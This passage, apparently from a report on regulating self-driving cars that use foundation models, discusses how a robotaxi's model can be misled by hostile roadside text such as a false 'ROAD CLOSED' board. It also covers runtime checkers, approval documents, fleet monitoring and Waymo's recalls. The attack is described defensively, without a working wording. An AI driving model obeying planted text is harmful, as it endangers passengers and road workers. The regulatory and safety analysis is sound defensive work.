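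Defenders of learned drivers can reply that the authority can assess the separate runtime checker without completely understanding the model. This works for wrong-way turns, but the doubters currently have the better argument about legal detours and needless stops, which the checker accepts. A weaker reply is that examiners license human drivers after a short test without understanding their brains, which ignores the weaknesses that a whole fleet shares.

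The Alliance supports the UN rules but warns against turning uncertain benchmarks into binding law too early. It objects that the term "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't limit the number of scenarios and could "create an infinite test space". The test space for a car that reads text is in fact almost infinite. Canada's representative made a related point about AI in January 2026, urging UN experts to engage with industry and not to treat regulation as mature enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026).

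Delay is also risky, because while the law leaves the treatment of hostile text open, an authority that overlooks such text can approve a car that other countries then have to accept. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe-autonomy research at Warwick Manufacturing Group, welcomed the UN rules partly because common requirements prevent fragmented approaches. Khastgir also praised them as technology-neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

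Under technology-neutral rules, an authority could still ask every applicant whose instructions the car may follow and what attack its safety case assumes, without prescribing an architecture or a list of signs. The UN group has until January 2029 to deliver proposed amendments. Its first meeting in this phase runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, and the agenda includes SOTIF assessment and end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

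### The false board in the robotaxi's application

Suppose the robotaxi team applies for approval in a European country in 2027, after Regulation No. 185 has entered into force. The regulator might find the false board in these documents:

| Document | What it should contain about the board | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management records | Who is responsible for disputed inputs, and how test results lead to changes | Authority that audits the management system |
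| Cybersecurity risk assessment | Attack paths, ratings and countermeasures | Authority responsible for Regulation No. 155 |
| ODD description | Roads, languages and kinds of roadside text the car has to handle | Authority responsible for Regulation No. 185 |
| Safety concept | The board as a foreseeable situation, the limits on unofficial text, and the checker | Authority responsible for Regulation No. 185 |
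| Safety case | The claim about hazardous manoeuvres caused by text, with the reasons to doubt it | Independent reviewer, then the authority |
| Test reports | The logged scenes, trials of the checker and fallback, and evidence that the simulator is credible | Independent reviewer, then the authority |
| Confirmatory test report | Results with boards that the authority chose | The authority writes it |

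The entries have to agree across documents. If the cybersecurity assessment rates the attack as "very likely" but the safety concept assumes that nearly all boards are genuine, the authority should ask why. Such conflicts are easier to find if the team gives the weakness "obeys text on unofficial boards" the same reference number in every document. This is especially useful when there are two authorities and neither reads everything.

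A regulator who reads only a summary can also miss the problem. In its *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA proposed giving the regulator a safety case report, because the full safety cases might be impractical to scrutinise. That would save time, but the robotaxi's report would have to include the assumed attack at ten junctions and the danger from map errors, not just a statement that the team "considered adversarial inputs".

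The authority could then test the car with its own boards. Suppose an inspector puts up ten different boards on a test track and the car handles all ten correctly. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the failure rate for similar boards is below about 26%, so it can't confirm that the checker meets its limit of four misses in a million. The test can still expose a very poor system, because a car that obeyed half of all hostile boards would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. A car that obeyed one in ten would pass about a third of the time.

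The inspector should also ask for the log of rejected paths. The car may have driven past every board because the model ignored them or because the checker stopped ten wrong turns. The second case would still be useful evidence that the checker works, but it would mean the car depends on its map wherever someone puts up a similar board.

A test track can't show whether the map of the city is right, so HORIBA MIRA's proposal to separate approval of the vehicle from approval of its deployment in a particular place would suit the robotaxi well. The authority approving the vehicle could examine the model, checker and fallback. The authority approving deployment could choose junctions from the operator's service area, compare the map with the actual one-way signs, and withhold permission for any street where the two don't match.

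## Watching the fleet and changing the model after release

Approval depends on what the robotaxi team knew when it applied. Once the cars carry passengers, people can invent wordings that mislead the model and share them online. The cars then become more dangerous even though their software and the roads haven't changed. Most conventional triggering conditions, such as low sun, don't spread like this.

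The four areas of ISO 21448 capture only part of the problem. A wording that thousands of people have read on a forum stays in Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) until someone on the team sees it. It can also become common overnight, as in the example with 5,000 wrong turns a day, without changing areas.

### What to observe and how to respond

ISO added Clause 13, on the operation phase, in the 2022 edition. The clause covers topics for observation, then a process for evaluating and resolving SOTIF issues.

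For the robotaxi, the topics should follow the SOTIF chain of causes. The team would watch for hazardous behaviour, triggering conditions missing from its list, and unforeseen misuse. It would also check its assumptions, such as the estimate that a car encounters a misleading board at most once in 100,000 km. The fleet can provide much of the evidence, including rejected paths, passengers' complaints, calls to remote operators and the safety performance indicators in the safety case.

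The team should also keep a sample of the ordinary text that the cars read. If it stores only incidents, it can't tell whether the cars obeyed ten boards out of a dozen or out of ten thousand. The fleet's log contains only text the cars have already read, so someone also has to follow forums, research papers and incidents at other companies to learn about a wording before it reaches the city. The supplier of the foundation model should also pass on jailbreaks that its other customers report.

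When monitoring reveals a problem, the team has to decide whether the remaining risk still meets the acceptance criteria. If it doesn't, the team changes the function and repeats the analysis, as it would before release.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model itself in more detail. Clause 14 of the August 2024 draft covers measures during operation. It starts with planning, followed by periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, technical measures, guidance to prevent misuse, field data collection, field risk evaluation and countermeasures. The last step is headed "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", so a retrained model needs new tests and a new approval before it returns to the cars.

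The periodic re-evaluation is particularly useful against hostile text because it is due even if nothing has gone wrong, and a year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has tried one.

### A video of a car obeying a board

Suppose someone posts a video of a robotaxi turning into a one-way street beside a "ROAD CLOSED" board. The employee who sees it has to reach someone with the authority to restrict the fleet, even on a weekend. An engineer can then compare the video's time and place with the car's log. If the log contains the wrong turn, the company has a safety problem regardless of who filmed it or why.

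The next decision is the easiest to get wrong because the standards give the safety and security teams grounds to each treat the board as the other's responsibility. If each team waits for the other, the cars will keep driving and, at the rate in the earlier example, make about 200 wrong turns an hour.

The company should therefore decide before release that a hazardous manoeuvre leads to a restriction whatever its cause. The two teams can then share one record and classify the event afterwards. The classification still affects whom the company has to notify and what it publishes. A report on a safety defect has to describe what goes wrong, whereas a security team would want to keep the exact wording that caused it private until the cars can resist it.

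Someone also has to choose the restriction:

| Restriction | What it prevents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the junction | Wrong turns at this board | Copies may appear elsewhere |
| Turn only into streets whose direction the team has surveyed | Wrong-way turns, whatever the text | Longer routes, and legal detours remain possible |
| Switch off the influence of unofficial text | Most responses to boards | Cars ignore genuine warnings too |
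| Finish current trips and park | Nearly all harm from the fleet | Passengers lose the service, and parked cars may block streets |

Avoiding the junction disrupts service least, but it is enough only if there is just one board. A better first step would be to also limit turns across the city, then relax that limit once the engineers know the cause. If the company can't impose the limit within minutes, it should park the fleet.

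The engineers then have to explain why the runtime checker accepted the turn. The checker doesn't read text and should have used its map to reject the path, so the video shows at least two weaknesses, one in the model that followed the board and another in the map or the checker. A team that focuses on the board could spend a month retraining the model and leave a map error in place. If the map is wrong, correcting it could prevent wrong-way turns at that street the same day, although the model would still follow boards elsewhere.

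The team should test the fix on the original board first, then on new wordings and colours chosen by people who did not design the fix. A search program should also make more attempts than it did before release. The team also has to check that the car still responds to genuine closure notices.

Finally, someone has to decide when the fleet may resume. The conditions for resuming should be written down before the fix is ready, and the manager responsible for the fleet's revenue should not make the decision. A common mistake would be to lift a restriction because nothing has happened while it was in force. If the cars have not driven past any boards, a week without incidents is no evidence that they can do so safely.

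### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo faced similar decisions in 2026, although no attacker was involved. Its robotaxis repeatedly entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The dates up to June in the table below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. Under American law, a recall requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect and remedy it, which for software can mean an update.

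The later dates come from press reports. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, uses the new recall documents to describe the autumn events. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the action by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports the date of the new filing.

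| Date in 2026 | Event or action |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its reviews, which lead to limits on freeway driving |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving until it has found and addressed the causes |
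| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 | Software updates begin |
| June 25 | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| June 29 | All cars capable of driverless operation have the update |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane events |
| November 9 | Three more events |
| November 11 | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |
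| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall, with no final remedy yet |

Waymo must have known about roadworks, but it seems not to have identified particular ways its system could mishandle them. According to its filing, the system failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In SOTIF terms, these are insufficiencies in perception and planning that lead to the same hazardous behaviour. The filing doesn't identify the component responsible, so the case is better evidence about handling problems in service than about foundation models.

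The company reacted quickly in May, restricting freeway driving the day after seven cars entered the closed lanes. Its response in April is less reassuring, because the filing records no committee review between the event on April 11 and April 20, by which time five more events had occurred.

Besides improving its detection of construction zones, Waymo's June remedy gave them more priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved its identification of planned closures and enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered one anyway. In a statement to Engadget, reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, the company described both the restriction and the recall as voluntary. The return to freeways appears to have been gradual, since on July 29 Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run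 on freeways again*, still described it as starting.

It would have been almost impossible to prove on the road that the fix worked before resuming. The filing lists 13 events between April 11 and May 18, but they fell on only three days. Because the cars share their software, it is safer to count three failures in 38 days than 13 independent ones. To show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that, Waymo would have needed

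3 / (0.1 × 3/38) = 380 days

of similar freeway driving without a failure. It resumed 37 days after the May restriction. That is not unreasonable in itself, because simulation and closed-course tests can supply other evidence, but it means that the return to the road was still partly a test.

By autumn, the cars were entering closed lanes again. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV concluded incursions kept happening despite corrective actions and restrictions. It is unclear whether the June remedy failed or the new closures exposed another weakness. Either way, entering a closed lane was by then a known hazard. Three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on November 5, and whatever Waymo did in response did not prevent the three events on November 9.

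Waymo replied that the Burlingame events caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". It also says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure matters for the fleet's overall risk, but it does not resolve the DMV's objection, because a car can be safer than a human on average and still respond unacceptably to one kind of situation, such as a closed lane, where the people working there bear the risk. Potter reports that before freeways reopen, the DMV wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

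Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November. Claims Journal reports that one of its cars followed a police officer's directions and then had a collision after something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this on November 6. The case is relevant to the robotaxi team because a car that accepts instructions has to retain a valid one after it can no longer detect the person who gave it.

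Waymo's response to flooded roads is a clearer example of restricting first and repairing later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on May 6, describes cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. NHTSA says Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated the maps in every affected car by April 20, but the agency still required an amended report describing the final remedy.

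The comparison with hostile text has limits because an attacker could have tested the new software on its first day, while the first of the autumn events came more than three months after the return to freeways began.

### Why retraining is hard to confine

When engineers change one rule in a conventional program, they can trace which other parts use it. A neural network has no separate part that makes it obey unofficial boards. Training it to ignore one board adjusts weights that it also uses to handle other signs, passengers' requests and empty roads. Engineers can limit how many weights they change, but even a small change may affect how the model responds to unrelated inputs.

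In the Waymo case, the cars ignored genuine closure signs. A developer with the same problem might train its model to give such signs more weight, but that could also make the model more likely to obey the false "ROAD CLOSED" board. Training the model to distrust boards could instead send it into a construction zone.

There is still little evidence from driving models. Teymoorianfard and colleagues' comparison of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 shows that resistance to altered text can improve between versions while the attacks that still succeed reduce safety more consistently. However, NVIDIA did not produce the newer version to fix the model's response to one sign, and no published study appears to have retrained a driving model against a single hostile text and then tested the rest of its driving.

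NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which covers Waymo's school-bus recall, lists the affected software as beginning with the August 20, 2025 release and ending before the November 5 release. An update therefore probably introduced the error, though not necessarily through retraining. Field monitoring found a case on September 22 in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

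Incidents continued after the correction. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* reports that the agency began examining the remedy on November 6, 2026, because most of the reported incidents came after its full deployment on November 17, 2025. That majority alone doesn't show that the update was useless, because the period after deployment was about four times as long as the period from the August release to deployment. At an unchanged rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after deployment, so a smaller majority could mean that the rate had fallen. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to compare incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after deployment.

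For the robotaxi, different fixes invalidate different amounts of evidence:

| Change | What it can affect | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a junction | Routes | Checks of the replacement routes |
| Correct one street on the map | Route planner and checker at that street | Survey and tests there |
| Add a rule to the checker | Every path it judges | Trials of the checker and fallback |
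| Filter the text before the model reads it | Every response to text | Tests with irrelevant text and with genuine notices |
| Retrain the model | Every path it proposes | All tests of the model, and any vehicle trials that used its old paths |

The new model in the last row may also affect which earlier evidence still applies. The checker's 925,000 trials remain valid if they covered wrong turns in general. If the engineers collected the wrong turns from the old model, the trials may no longer represent what the checker will face, because the new model may make different mistakes. The fleet's record of kilometres without a wrong turn also applies only to the old model.

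Repeating the model's 123,000-scene test is affordable, but a pass would not rule out a new problem. Suppose retraining makes the model stop in a live lane in response to one text in a million, and the checker accepts the stop. The chance that the test includes no such text is

e^(−0.123) ≈ 88%.

The fleet reads 40 million texts a day, so it would then make about 40 dangerous stops a day, against a limit of 0.04.

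The team could reduce this risk by updating 100 of its 10,000 cars first. These would read 400,000 texts a day, and within a week there would be a 94% chance of at least one such stop. The trial would cause about three dangerous stops on average, so it would be better to run it with safety drivers who can intervene. The team would also learn little about hostile wordings unless someone put one up where those cars drive. Meanwhile, the other 9,900 cars would still have the original weakness and need to stay under the restriction.

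### What UN Regulation No. 156 requires

UN Regulation No. 156 sets rules for software updates in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. As under Regulation No. 155, the manufacturer first needs a certificate for its management system, valid for up to three years, and then approval for the vehicle type.

The management system must track the software versions in each vehicle and identify which other systems an update could affect. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check that it is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it and assess whether it changes anything relevant to their type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. The manufacturer must also document each update and protect it from tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle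 must return to its previous version or enter a safe state. For any update installed while driving, the manufacturer must show that this is safe.

The regulation counts digital data as software, so it covers new model weights and presumably a system prompt stored in the car. It is less clear whether the regulation applies when part of the model runs in a data centre, because the operator could change the model's behaviour without updating any vehicle. The robotaxi team should put such changes through the same process.

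The effects of a retrained model are harder to identify. The team can list the components that receive the model's paths, but not the situations in which those paths have changed. It could run the old and new models on the same logged scenes and examine every large difference. Regulation No. 156 does not specify how many scenes are enough, so two manufacturers with equally well-kept records could have very different evidence that an update is safe.

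Manufacturers also need to respond quickly, but *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026), a thesis on updating self-driving software, argues that every update must go through rigorous safety processes and that this may make a rapid response harder. A hostile wording can spread within hours, while testing and approving a retrained model could take weeks. A manufacturer under that pressure may be tempted to classify the retraining as a minor change.

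The robotaxi team can reduce the pressure by building its emergency restrictions into the design the authority first approves. Operators could then close streets to the fleet or switch off spoken requests without installing new software. Going back to the previous model helps when an update causes a new fault, but it also brings back the weakness the update was meant to remove. If that is a weakness to a published wording, the team has to restore the original restrictions before it reinstalls the old model.
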